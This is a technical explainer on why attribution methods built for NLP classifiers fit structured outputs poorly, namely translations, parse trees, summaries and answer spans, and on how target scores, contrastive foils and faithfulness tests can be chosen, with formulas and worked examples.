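# Explaining structured prediction and span prediction models in NLP: translation, parsing, summarisation and reading comprehension

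## What are structured and span prediction, and how are classifiers explained?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds programs to handle human language. Many of its models are classifiers, which take in a text and return one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Structured prediction means predicting an output whose parts depend on each other, such as a sentence, a tree or a set of sentences. In span prediction, the output is a stretch of the input text, which the model usually finds by choosing where it starts and ends.

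Dev, Biyani and colleagues (2021) note in *Structured Prediction in NLP* that the number of possible outputs in structured prediction tends to grow exponentially with the size of the input. A sentiment classifier chooses between two labels however long the review is, whereas a twenty-word sentence has more than 10²⁵ possible parse trees. No program can score them all individually, so the model scores smaller pieces, and a further step, called decoding, turns those scores into one output.

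### From scores to an output

The sentiment classifier is the simple case. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, described a neural network that turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token's context. It also produces one vector *C* for the input as a whole. To choose among *K* labels, the classifier multiplies *C* by a weight matrix *W* with *K* rows, which gives one score per label. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, so that they become probabilities:

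$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(CW^{\top})$$

Decoding amounts to taking the largest.

A translator works token by token. With *x* for the source sentence and *y* for the translation,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the prefix, the part of the translation already generated. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one and moves on. Beam search keeps several partial outputs going and drops the weaker ones; Liu and Lapata (2019), in *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders*, kept five of them in a summariser that writes its own sentences, and continued until the model produced an end marker. Whatever token decoding picks joins the prefix, so an early choice affects every later probability.

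A dependency parser links each word to its head, the word on which it grammatically depends. In "Casey hugged Kim", the example that Dozat and Manning (2016), in *Deep Biaffine Attention for Neural Dependency Parsing*, use, both names depend on "hugged", and "hugged" depends on an artificial root token. Their parser computes a score for every pair of a word *i* and a possible head *j*:

$$s_{ij} = h_j^{\top} U\, d_i + h_j^{\top} u$$

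Here $h_j$ is the vector for word *j* as a head, $d_i$ is the vector for word *i* as a dependent, and *U* and *u* are learned weights. The first term measures how well *j* suits *i* as a head, and the second measures how likely *j* is to have any dependents. The candidate heads are the words of the sentence plus the root, so the list of "labels" changes with every input. At test time, the parser uses a maximum spanning tree algorithm to find the tree with the highest total score. Choosing the best head for each word separately could produce a loop, for example if Casey's best-scoring head were Kim and Kim's were Casey. Once the tree is found, a separate classifier with a fixed list of labels assigns each link its grammatical relation.

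An extractive summariser copies whole sentences out of a document. Liu and Lapata also built one of these. It computes a vector $h_i$ for each sentence and passes it through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sigma(W_o h_i + b_o)$$

Decoding ranks the sentences by this score and takes the top three, but skips any sentence that shares three consecutive words with one already chosen. It may therefore skip the second-ranked sentence because it overlaps with the first.

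The reading-comprehension model receives a question and a passage and returns a span of the passage. In the BERT version, training adds just two vectors, *S* for starts and *E* for ends. With $T_i$ for the vector of token *i*, the probability that the answer starts there is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S \cdot T_j}}$$

and the end has an analogous formula. A span from *i* to *j* scores $S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j$, and decoding returns the best span whose end does not come before its start. A passage of 100 tokens has 5,050 such spans. Where some questions have no answer in the passage, the model also computes a score for "no answer", and the best span has to beat it by a set margin.

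Large language models now do many of these tasks by generating text. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe a general move from specialised systems trained from scratch to general models that developers fine-tune or prompt. Any answer of several tokens from such a model is a structured output, whatever the task. Decoding in translation has also become more elaborate. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, entered all 23 language directions of this year's WMT, the field's annual comparison of translation systems. In their system, a language model writes candidate translations one after another, following a prompt that asks for refinements. Language models acting as judges then compare the candidates in pairs and vote for a winner, so the translator's own probabilities do not determine which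 translation the user sees. Choosing among finished candidates, or re-ranking, was already in use in 2025, when the WMT organisers cautioned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that their automatic metrics might favour systems that do it.

### Attribution on a classifier

*Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes local explanations, which concern one prediction, from global ones, which concern the model's whole behaviour. It also distinguishes post-hoc methods, which are applied to a finished model, from explanations built into the model. The standard tools for classifiers are local and post-hoc. Most of them produce an attribution, which is a set of scores measuring how much each part of the input contributed to some number the model computes, called the target score and written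 *s(x)* below. For a classifier, the probability of the predicted label is an obvious choice of target score, but structured outputs have no such obvious candidate.

The cheapest attribution uses the gradient, the rate at which the target score changes as the input changes. Words are not numbers, so the gradient runs with respect to the embedding $e(x_i)$, the vector that stands for token *i* at the entrance to the network. It has as many components as the embedding has, and there are two common ways to reduce it to one score per token, which Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, write as

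$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial s}{\partial e(x_i)} \right\rVert_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial e(x_i)}\right)^{\top} e(x_i)$$

The gradient norm, on the left, is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a word that supports the label from one that counts against it. Gradient times input, on the right, can make this distinction. For a linear model, it equals the weight times the feature value, which people inspect anyway.

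Both methods are limited because a gradient describes only how the output changes very near the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example. A function rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods give *x* a score of zero, even though *x* alone raised the output from 0 to 1. Neural network outputs also flatten out when predictions are confident.

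Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline *x′*, an input meant to carry no information, and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is one half, the distance is 2, and *x* receives a score of 1, the full change in the output. This is an instance of completeness, the property that the attributions add up to the difference between the target score on the input and on the baseline:

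$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = s(x) - s(x')$$

In practice, users approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. If the scores do not add up as completeness requires, the user needs more points. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings, which corresponds to no actual sentence.

Occlusion needs no gradients. It replaces one token at a time with a neutral placeholder and records the drop in the target score:

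$$a_i = s(x) - s(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced})$$

Suppose a classifier gives "The film is not bad" a 0.78 probability of being positive. The figure is invented, but the pattern is typical of negation.

| Word replaced | Probability of "positive" | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.77 | +0.01 |
| film | 0.75 | +0.03 |
| is | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| not | 0.06 | +0.72 |
| bad | 0.35 | +0.43 |

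"Not" correctly gets the highest score. But "bad" also scores as strong evidence for a positive review, because removing it leaves a stray "not". The scores also sum to 1.19, more than any probability can be. If replacing both "not" and "bad" leaves a probability of 0.50, the two words together moved the prediction by only 0.28, yet occlusion gives them a combined score of 1.15. Occlusion does not satisfy completeness, and its scores are misleading when words act jointly, because it removes only one word at a time.

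LIME removes many. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate perturbations, changed versions of the input, by deleting random subsets of its words, and run the classifier on each. They then fit a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one near this input. The surrogate *g* is linear, with one weight per word, and the fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(s(z) - g(z)\big)^2$$

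where $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to perturbations that stay close to the original. A cap on the number of non-zero weights keeps the result readable, and those weights are the explanation. One of their test cases was a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed it leaning on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure alone would have hidden this.

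Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. With the words as players and *F* as the set of all of them, word *i* receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[s(S \cup \{i\}) - s(S)\big]$$

which is the change that the word makes when it joins the others, averaged over every order in which the words could arrive. For "not" and "bad", with the rest of the sentence held in place, there are two orders. If "not" arrives first it moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.35, and if it arrives second, from 0.06 to 0.78. The average is +0.285. The same sum for "bad" gives −0.005. The two add up to 0.28, exactly the effect that the pair had, and "bad" no longer passes for praise.

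Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must sum to the model's output (measured from a base value), absent features must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when a change to the model increases that feature's contribution. Computing Shapley values exactly requires evaluating every subset of the words, about a million for a twenty-word sentence. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if its distance weighting is replaced with a particular formula, which gives a practical way to estimate them.

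Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with a baseline of zero and an input of *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 3. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to *x*₁, while Shapley values split it equally. Both satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

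### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that two standards for judging an attribution should be kept separate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model relied on. An explanation that highlights "Posting" in a post about atheism is implausible but may still be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about convincing explanations that misdescribe the model, because people will act on them.

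To measure plausibility, researchers compare the highlighted words with those that human annotators marked. Faithfulness is harder, since nobody has a record of what the model "really" used. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven data sets, proposed two tests that have come into wide use. Let *r* be the highlighted words, the rationale:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \setminus r) \qquad\quad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(r)$$

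Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the rationale is removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the rationale is kept, so lower is better, despite the name. For attributions that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues compute each metric using the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words as the rationale, then average the results.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency should be used together, as "The film is not bad" shows. Highlighting "not" alone gives a comprehensiveness of 0.72. Highlighting "not bad", which any reader would consider the better explanation, gives only 0.28, because removing both words leaves a neutral sentence rather than a negative one. Sufficiency, where lower is better, favours "not bad". If "not bad" by itself scores 0.75 and "not" by itself 0.36, their sufficiency figures are 0.03 and 0.42.

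On real data, the two standards can favour different methods. DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with attention weights, which a network uses to mix information from different tokens, in a classifier of film reviews. Attention agreed better with the human annotators (0.417 against 0.280 on a measure of ranking quality), while LIME had the higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129, with 0.058 for random scores). Yin and colleagues later ran a similar test on sentiment sentences. LIME scored 0.562 and occlusion 0.498, but gradient times input scored only 0.257, not far above the 0.202 for random scores.

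Some caution is due with all such figures, because a review with its key words cut out is unlike anything the model saw in training, and the drop may partly reflect the damage to the text. LIME and occlusion also work by removing words, so a test that does the same probably favours them. Yin and colleagues instead measured how small a change to the highlighted words' embeddings would flip the prediction. On this measure the plain gradient norm beat occlusion, although it had lost on comprehensiveness.

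## Why do explanation methods built for classifiers not carry over?

Gradients, occlusion, LIME and Shapley values all assume a target score *s(x)* that the user can compute for any version of the input and that means the same thing each time. A sentiment classifier provides such a score because it still returns a probability of "positive" after half the review is deleted. Translation, parsing, summarisation and reading-comprehension models break this assumption in several separate ways, and fixing one does not fix the others.

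As early as 2017, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola pointed out in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models* that structured predictions vary in size and complexity, so anyone explaining one must decide which parts to explain as well as how. They added that LIME assumes an input with a fixed-size representation. Wallace, Gardner and Singh listed "Interpretation Beyond Classification" among the open problems at the end of *Interpreting Predictions of NLP Models*, their tutorial at the 2020 EMNLP conference, with machine translation as the example. In 2024, Zhao and Shan wrote in *ReAGent* that it was still unknown whether the classifier methods are faithful when applied to text generation.

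### No single number to explain

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a language model that translates "The dog is black." as "Le chien est noir." A user could ask about the probability of the whole French sentence, the probability of "noir" given "Le chien est", or how much higher "noir" scored than "blanc". Each is a legitimate target score, and each can give a different attribution. The words "Le chien est" help to predict that "noir" comes next, but "black" accounts for its meaning.

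Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) observe in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* that LIME and Shapley values need a function that returns a real number, but a generator returns text. Some commercial models return only text, so the user cannot use the output's probability as that number and has to measure how similar two texts are instead.

With a classifier, one can also list the probability of every label to see the alternatives. Generated text has too many possible outputs for this, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁷⁵ different outputs of sixteen tokens. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) identifies this as the main obstacle to using ordinary Shapley values on generated text, because decoding recovers only a tiny fraction of the output probabilities.

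### A set of answers that changes with the input

A classifier's labels stay the same when the text is edited, but for many structured models, deleting a single word or sentence changes the list of possible outputs.

| Output | Possible outputs | After one deletion from the input |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment label | 2 | 2 |
| Answer span in a 100-token passage | 5,050 | 4,950 |
| Summary made of 3 sentences out of 30 | 4,060 | 3,654 |
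| Dependency tree over 20 words | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| Translation of 16 tokens, vocabulary of 50,000 | 1.5 × 10⁷⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁷⁵ |

A sentence of *n* words has $n^{n-1}$ possible trees, according to the entry *Number of labeled rooted trees with n nodes* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Three words have 9 possible trees and ten words have a billion. The formula assumes that exactly one word attaches to the artificial root. If several words can attach to it, the count is $(n+1)^{n-1}$, which gives the more than 10²⁵ trees mentioned earlier for twenty words. With either formula, deleting one of the twenty words reduces the number of possible trees by about 98%.

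This problem affects models that build their outputs from pieces of the input, but not translation models, whose vocabulary is fixed. *Pointer Networks* (2015) introduced a neural network whose outputs are positions in its input, and presents its "variable sized output dictionaries" as an advantage over earlier models. They are an advantage for prediction, but they cause this problem for explanation methods.

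Identifying an answer by its token position causes trouble for explanation methods that delete tokens. Suppose the answer to a question is "1932", which is token 17 of the passage. If LIME deletes token 5, "1932" becomes token 16, and "starts at token 17" now refers to the word after it. A surrogate model fitted to the probability of "starts at token 17" would therefore mix the scores of different words.

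Occlusion with a placeholder keeps the positions fixed, but it causes a subtler problem because the words of the passage are also the candidate answers. For example, two dates in a passage might each have a probability of 0.45 of being the start of the answer. If a placeholder with almost no chance of being the start replaces the second date, and no other score changes, the softmax raises the first date's probability to 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. Occlusion therefore gives the second date a score of −0.37, as if it were strong evidence against the first. But the model's raw score for the first date is unchanged, and its probability rose only because a competing candidate was removed.

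### Parts that depend on one another

A parser cannot choose each word's head separately, because the choices could form a loop like the one between Casey and Kim. *Formal Constraints on Dependency Syntax* (Gómez-Rodríguez and Alemany-Puig, 2026) splits the requirement that a parse be a tree into two rules: every word except the root word has exactly one head, and no chain of links leads back to where it began. In "Casey hugged Kim", each of the three words has three candidate heads (the other two words and the artificial root), which makes 27 combinations, but only 9 are trees with a single root word.

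Some invented scores show what this does to an attribution. Let "hugged" be the root word throughout.

| Link | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Casey depends on "hugged" | 4 | 4 |
| Casey depends on Kim | 5 | 5 |
| Kim depends on "hugged" | 3 | 6 |
| Kim depends on Casey | 6 | 6 |

Before the change, each name scores highest with the other as its head, but choosing both would create a loop. The best legal tree makes Casey depend on "hugged" and Kim depend on Casey, for a total of 10. After the change, the best tree makes Kim depend on "hugged" and Casey depend on Kim, for a total of 11. Casey has a new head, although the scores for Casey's two possible heads are the same as before. An attribution computed from those two scores would assign zero to whatever caused the switch.

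The general problem, as Seyyedsalehi, Soleymani and Rabiee (2022) state in *SOInter*, is that an input feature may affect one output variable only through its effect on the others. They write that existing methods can be applied to a single output variable, but only by ignoring the rest.

How much an explanation loses by ignoring the constraint depends on how well the parser has learned to follow it, which varies between parsers and languages. *Please Mind the Root* (2020) examined this for the rule that only one link may leave the artificial root. It tested strong parsers of the time on many languages and found that they often learned to give illegal trees lower probabilities, but less reliably when training data were scarce. In the worst case, 24% of the outputs broke the rule.

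In generated text, each token depends on the tokens before it. Nguyen ran integrated gradients on a language model answering 120 questions, with answers of up to 16 tokens. On average, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. The question also shaped those earlier tokens, so its lower share does not mean it mattered less. Nguyen calls the assumption that it did the self-attribution fallacy, and describes how it could mislead someone debugging a summariser. The attribution for an invented fact might fall mostly on the preceding words of the summary, leading the developer to adjust the decoding when the cause may be a passage in the source document.

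### Decoding hides small changes

Joachim Wagner notes in a summary of the EMNLP tutorial that a small change to the input usually has no effect on the final discrete output, so one has to look at numbers near the model's output layer instead. For example, if the best answer span outscores the runner-up by 1.7 points, a change that moves each span's score by 0.1 leaves the answer the same. The gradient of the answer is therefore zero almost everywhere, and it is undefined at the few points where the answer changes.

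For a classifier, a method can explain the probability of the label instead of the label itself. For structured outputs, the model's scores can be a poor substitute for the output, because the output may also depend heavily on decoding. Suppose Liu and Lapata's extractive summariser gives one sentence 0.84 and a second 0.81, but leaves the second out because the two overlap. The gradient of the second score can explain why that sentence scored so well, but not why the summary omits it. Similarly, the translation model's probabilities in Wu and colleagues' WMT26 system don't explain why the final translation was chosen, because other models make that choice.

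Discrete choices inside the network can cause similar problems. Nguyen's language model was a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The model kept switching sub-networks along the path that integrated gradients follow, and the attributions did not add up to the total that completeness requires. Holding the selection of sub-networks fixed substantially reduced the gap. A classifier of the same design would also be affected, but a generator makes these choices for every token it writes.

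### Damaged inputs and moving answers

Removing words is a questionable way to test a classifier, and with a parser the test can become meaningless. Yin and colleagues note that deleting words changes the tree drastically and may prevent the parser from producing a sensible parse. For example, deleting "hugged" from "Casey hugged Kim" leaves "Casey Kim", which looks like one person's full name. The parser cannot give the link from "Casey" to "hugged" a lower score, because "hugged" is no longer in the sentence.

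A deletion can also change which output is correct. If a user removes "not" from "The dog is not black", a good translation model should drop the French negation, so the output changes because the model is working properly. Something similar happens in sentiment analysis, but most words there can be deleted without changing the correct label. In translation, nearly every content word has a counterpart in the output, so nearly every deletion requires a different translation. In reading comprehension, deleting "1932" from the passage may remove the only correct answer.

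An alternative is to change the input into another sensible text. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call this "a major challenge with any structured inputs", and trained a separate neural network to produce variations of a sentence with related meanings. Zhao and Shan replace random tokens with ones that a language model predicts for the gaps. Later work supports this approach. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) used generated counterfactuals, which are fluent rewritings of the input, to test attribution methods on language models. Results were consistent across different counterfactual generators, but not across other ways of replacing tokens. The difference mattered most for off-the-shelf models that had not been fine-tuned on the data set in question.

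An input's fluency does not determine which output is correct. "The dog is white" is a fluent sentence, but its French translation should not contain "noir" ("black").

### Too many scores

Explaining a classifier's prediction for an 800-token article takes 800 attribution scores, one per token. If a summariser turns the same article into 60 tokens, scoring every input token against every output token takes 48,000, and that excludes any influence of the summary's earlier words on its later ones. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola represent such scores as a graph linking input tokens to output tokens, but concede that it may be too dense to interpret unless both texts are short. PartitionSHAP, the default text method in a popular software library for Shapley values, produces one set of scores per output token. Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider this harder to interpret, partly because the reader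 has to pick a token before seeing any scores. Adding the sets together gives a single map, but it no longer shows which part of the input influenced which part of the output.

The amount of computation depends on the method. A gradient method generally needs one backward pass through the network for each output token it explains separately. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which adds information about the curvature of the target score, reports computation that grows roughly linearly with the number of output tokens. Perturbation methods scale better if they use rescoring, which measures how probable the original output remains after a change to the input. One run of the model then gives new probabilities for all 60 tokens.

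Perturbation methods are hard to carry over because they need so many model runs. LIME makes thousands of perturbations by default, regardless of input length, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues judge prohibitive for large language models. They suggest about ten per unit of input, so an article split into 30 sentences would need about 300. Enouen and colleagues reported in 2023 that computing token-level Shapley values for long documents took hours with conventional methods. Their speed-ups reduced this to minutes, or to seconds if each document gets only one score.

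### Is a structured output only many classifications?

A language model picks each token from a fixed vocabulary, a parser picks a head for each word, and a tagger picks a tag, so one could try to explain each choice with existing classifier methods. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) reason that because each generation step is a classification, any attribution method for classifiers can explain it.

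*xDBTagger* (Usta, Karakayali and Ulusoy, 2022) uses LIME to explain a tagging model one word at a time. The system turns English questions into database queries, and begins by tagging each word with the part of the database it refers to, or with "O" if it refers to none. LIME is designed for models that give the whole text one label, so the system uses a wrapper that hides all the model's outputs except one word's tag, runs LIME on that tag, and moves on to the next word. To save time, it skips every word tagged "O". For "Who is the director of the series House of Cards produced by Netflix?", it explains seven words instead of thirteen.

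The approach is sound when the decisions are independent. If a summariser kept every sentence that scored above 0.5, with no other rule, it would be a set of yes-or-no classifiers, and one could explain each separately. The approach is also sound for single-token answers.

The log-probability of a fixed output is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Gradients and Shapley values are linear, so the attributions for a sum are the sums of the attributions for its terms. Anyone who wants to know how the source sentence affects the log-probability of one particular translation can therefore explain each token's prediction separately and add up the results.

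But people often want to know why a particular token is there, and then the sum does not help. Each step takes its prefix as given, while a different source would probably have produced a different prefix. The full effect of the source on token *t* runs through

$$p(y_t \mid x) = \sum_{y_{<t}} p(y_{<t} \mid x)\, p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where the sum covers every possible prefix. For the tenth token and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 2 × 10⁴² prefixes. Explaining the step by itself amounts to keeping one of them.

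Suppose a model is asked how many pens remain when someone with 3 boxes of 4 pens gives away 5. It writes that there were 12 pens, and then that 7 remain. Once it has written "12", it can get the 7 from "12" and "5" alone, so an attribution for that step may assign almost no weight to the "3" and the "4" in the question. Yet if there had been 2 boxes, the model should have written 8 and then 3. Walker and Ewetz tested how much this indirect influence matters by tracing it back through the earlier tokens, on four language models and three data sets. This improved the attributions by up to 40% on average over the usual practice of summing direct effects. However, they deliberately chose tasks that need several steps of reasoning, and for an output of one token or one sentence their method gives the same result as the stepwise one, so the gain on a short translation could be much smaller.

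Joint decisions are also a problem, even when there is no prefix. The tagger in xDBTagger ends in a conditional random field, a layer that scores whole sequences of tags. It adds up a score for each word's tag and a score for each pair of neighbouring tags, and returns the sequence with the highest total. In the question about *House of Cards*, the first "of" gets an "O" and the second belongs to the title. LIME may well show that "House" and "Cards" support the tag of the second "of", but it cannot show whether they affected that tag directly or through their own tags, which a developer trying to correct the tagger might need to know.

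### What a suitable method needs

The reply therefore works for some outputs and some questions, and a method for the remaining ones has to provide more than a classifier's explanation does:

- A named part of the output, such as one word, one link in a tree or one whole answer, and preferably the alternative it is compared with.
- A target score that keeps its meaning when the input changes. For an answer span, this means following the words "1932" rather than position 17.
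- An account of the other outputs. The method may hold them fixed, let them change or trace influence through them, but the user has to know which.
- Perturbations that are well-formed texts, with some check on whether the correct output has changed.
- An explanation small enough to read, which will usually mean grouping tokens into phrases or sentences.
- A test that matches the question. Nguyen recommends changing only the parts of the input that received scores, keeping everything else as it was, and measuring the same target score. For a whole generated answer, that means rescoring the original text, since generating a new one would test something else.

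## Which part of the output should be explained, and by what score?

For generated text, the target score can describe one token, a choice between two tokens, a phrase or the whole output.

### The score of one token

At each step a language model computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. With $\ell_v$ for the logit of token *v*, the softmax gives the chosen token $y_t$ the log-probability

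$$\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \ell_{y_t} - \log \sum_v e^{\ell_v}$$

The logit, the log-probability and the probability itself are all reasonable target scores for the question "why this token?". For a given input, they put the vocabulary in the same order. They can still disagree about which input words mattered, because their gradients differ:

$$\nabla \log p(y_t) = \nabla \ell_{y_t} - \sum_v p(v)\, \nabla \ell_v \qquad\quad \nabla p(y_t) = p(y_t)\, \nabla \log p(y_t)$$

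The subtracted sum is the average effect on the whole vocabulary, weighted by probability. Suppose an input word raises every logit by 2. It gets a high attribution for the logit but none for the log-probability, because the chosen token has gained nothing on its competitors. This counts against explaining the logit, but the other two scores flatten out when the model is nearly certain. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.99, a small increase in its logit raises its log-probability by only about a hundredth as much.

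The gradients of the probability and the log-probability differ only by the factor $p(y_t)$, which is the same for every input word. A method that uses the gradient at a single point therefore ranks the words identically for both scores. Integrated gradients average the gradient over many points between the baseline and the input, and $p(y_t)$ changes from point to point, so the two rankings can differ.

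### One token instead of another

Explaining the score of a single token also mixes together different reasons for predicting it. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, gave the language model GPT-2 the text "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Gradient times input put the most weight on "from". That word explains why a verb ending in "-ing" comes next, but not why the verb was "barking" rather than "crying". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) notes more generally that such scores combine evidence for grammatical correctness with evidence for meaning.

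Their solution is to name an alternative, the foil $y_f$, and explain the difference between the two logits:

$$s(x) = \ell_{y_t} - \ell_{y_f} = \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_f \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The two forms are equal because both log-probabilities subtract the same sum over the vocabulary. Any influence that raises both tokens equally also cancels, which removes most of the weight on "from". The explanation points to "dog" when the foil is "crying", and to "stop", which suggests something unwelcome, when the foil is "walking".

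Yin and Neubig adapted three methods in this way. For gradient times input and for occlusion, the contrastive attribution is the attribution for the target minus the attribution for the foil. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses the same subtraction in a method that splits each logit into contributions from the input tokens. For the third method, the gradient norm, one has to subtract the gradients before taking the norm, because the norm discards the signs that allow them to cancel.

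Yin and Neubig tested the idea on BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs in which changing one word makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself", so a good explanation should rank it highly. They measured this with the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. On sentences of this type, gradient times input scored 0.497 for GPT-2, worse than random scores at 0.741, while its contrastive version scored 0.860. But on sentences such as "Phillip was lifting this mouse" (against "mice"), contrast lowered the score from 0.984 to 0.507. In these sentences the evidence, "this", is right before the target, where ordinary gradient times input already puts its weight. For most methods, the benefit of contrast grew with the distance between the evidence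 and the target.

This test measures plausibility more than faithfulness, since it assumes that the model relies on the grammatically relevant word. A second test measured whether explanations help people predict the model's behaviour. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a text and two candidate next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. The improvement from contrast was small and only just statistically significant. Participants found contrastive explanations useful more often than non-contrastive ones, most clearly with occlusion (65% against 47%).

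The method also works for translation. A model translating "You cannot bring your dog here" into French had written "Vous ne pouvez pas amener" and continued with "votre", the formal word for "your". When Yin and Neubig asked why it chose "votre", the explanation highlighted only English words. When they asked why it chose "votre" rather than the informal "ton", the explanation also highlighted the French words "Vous" and "pouvez", which set the level of formality. English does not make this distinction, so the English words could not have determined the choice.

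The foil is obvious here, but it may be hard to find in a long answer. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks covering instruction following, agentic tasks, mathematics and programming. For each failure, they looked for the first token where the answer went wrong and a replacement that would have put the model back on a correct path. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the replacement's by more than 1, or odds of more than about 2.7 to 1. They found such a pair for 41% of the mathematics failures, 17 to 21% of those on the other three benchmarks, and about a fifth of all failures.

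Where a pair existed, the explanation was often informative. One model had been told to write a travel plan without commas, but wrote a comma where "and" would have worked. The attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma, whereas it clearly did in a larger model of the same family. Many of the mathematics failures stayed unexplained. In one, the model wrote that 1.0175²⁰ is about 1.40 instead of 1.41, and it is hard to see which word of the prompt could account for the error. Tan and colleagues suggest comparing whole phrases or reasoning steps instead of tokens. Comparing tokens seems best suited to outputs where the choice to be explained is one word, such as a pronoun, a verb form or a mistranslated noun.

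### Phrases and whole outputs

For a stretch of generated text from token *a* to token *b*, the natural score is a sum over steps:

$$\log p(y_{a:b} \mid x, y_{<a}) = \sum_{t=a}^{b} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Setting *a* to 1 and *b* to the last token covers the whole output. (Models that select an answer span from a passage have start and end scores instead.) *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) used this sum to check whether language models rely on the same parts of a question when they answer it and when they explain their answer. Each input word received one score for the whole explanation, which could be up to 400 tokens long.

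An attribution score for the whole output can hide opposite effects on individual tokens. Suppose an output has two tokens, and an input word raises the log-probability of the first by 0.5 and lowers that of the second by 0.5. The first token becomes 1.65 times as likely and the second 0.61 times as likely, so the probability of the pair does not change and the word's attribution is zero. That score is correct for the output as a whole, but a user would be wrong to conclude that the model ignored the word, because the word affected both tokens.

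This happens with real models. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, gave a language model a text about Dave, a lawyer who lives in Palm Coast, Florida, and whose interests include "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". They estimated Shapley values for five details in the text. The first three columns of numbers are theirs, and the last two are calculated from them.

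| Detail | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking | Sum | Mean size, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lawyer | +0.76 | −0.20 | +0.03 | +0.59 | 0.33 |
| Dave | +0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 | −0.25 | 0.39 |
| FL | +0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.11 | 0.44 |
| His | +0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.10 | 0.18 |
| Palm Coast | +1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.74 |

"Palm Coast" has the strongest effect on golfing and on hiking, yet its sum is the closest to zero. Judged by the sum, the detail that matters most is "lawyer". (The full output also contains words such as "playing" and "and", whose scores would change the totals somewhat.)

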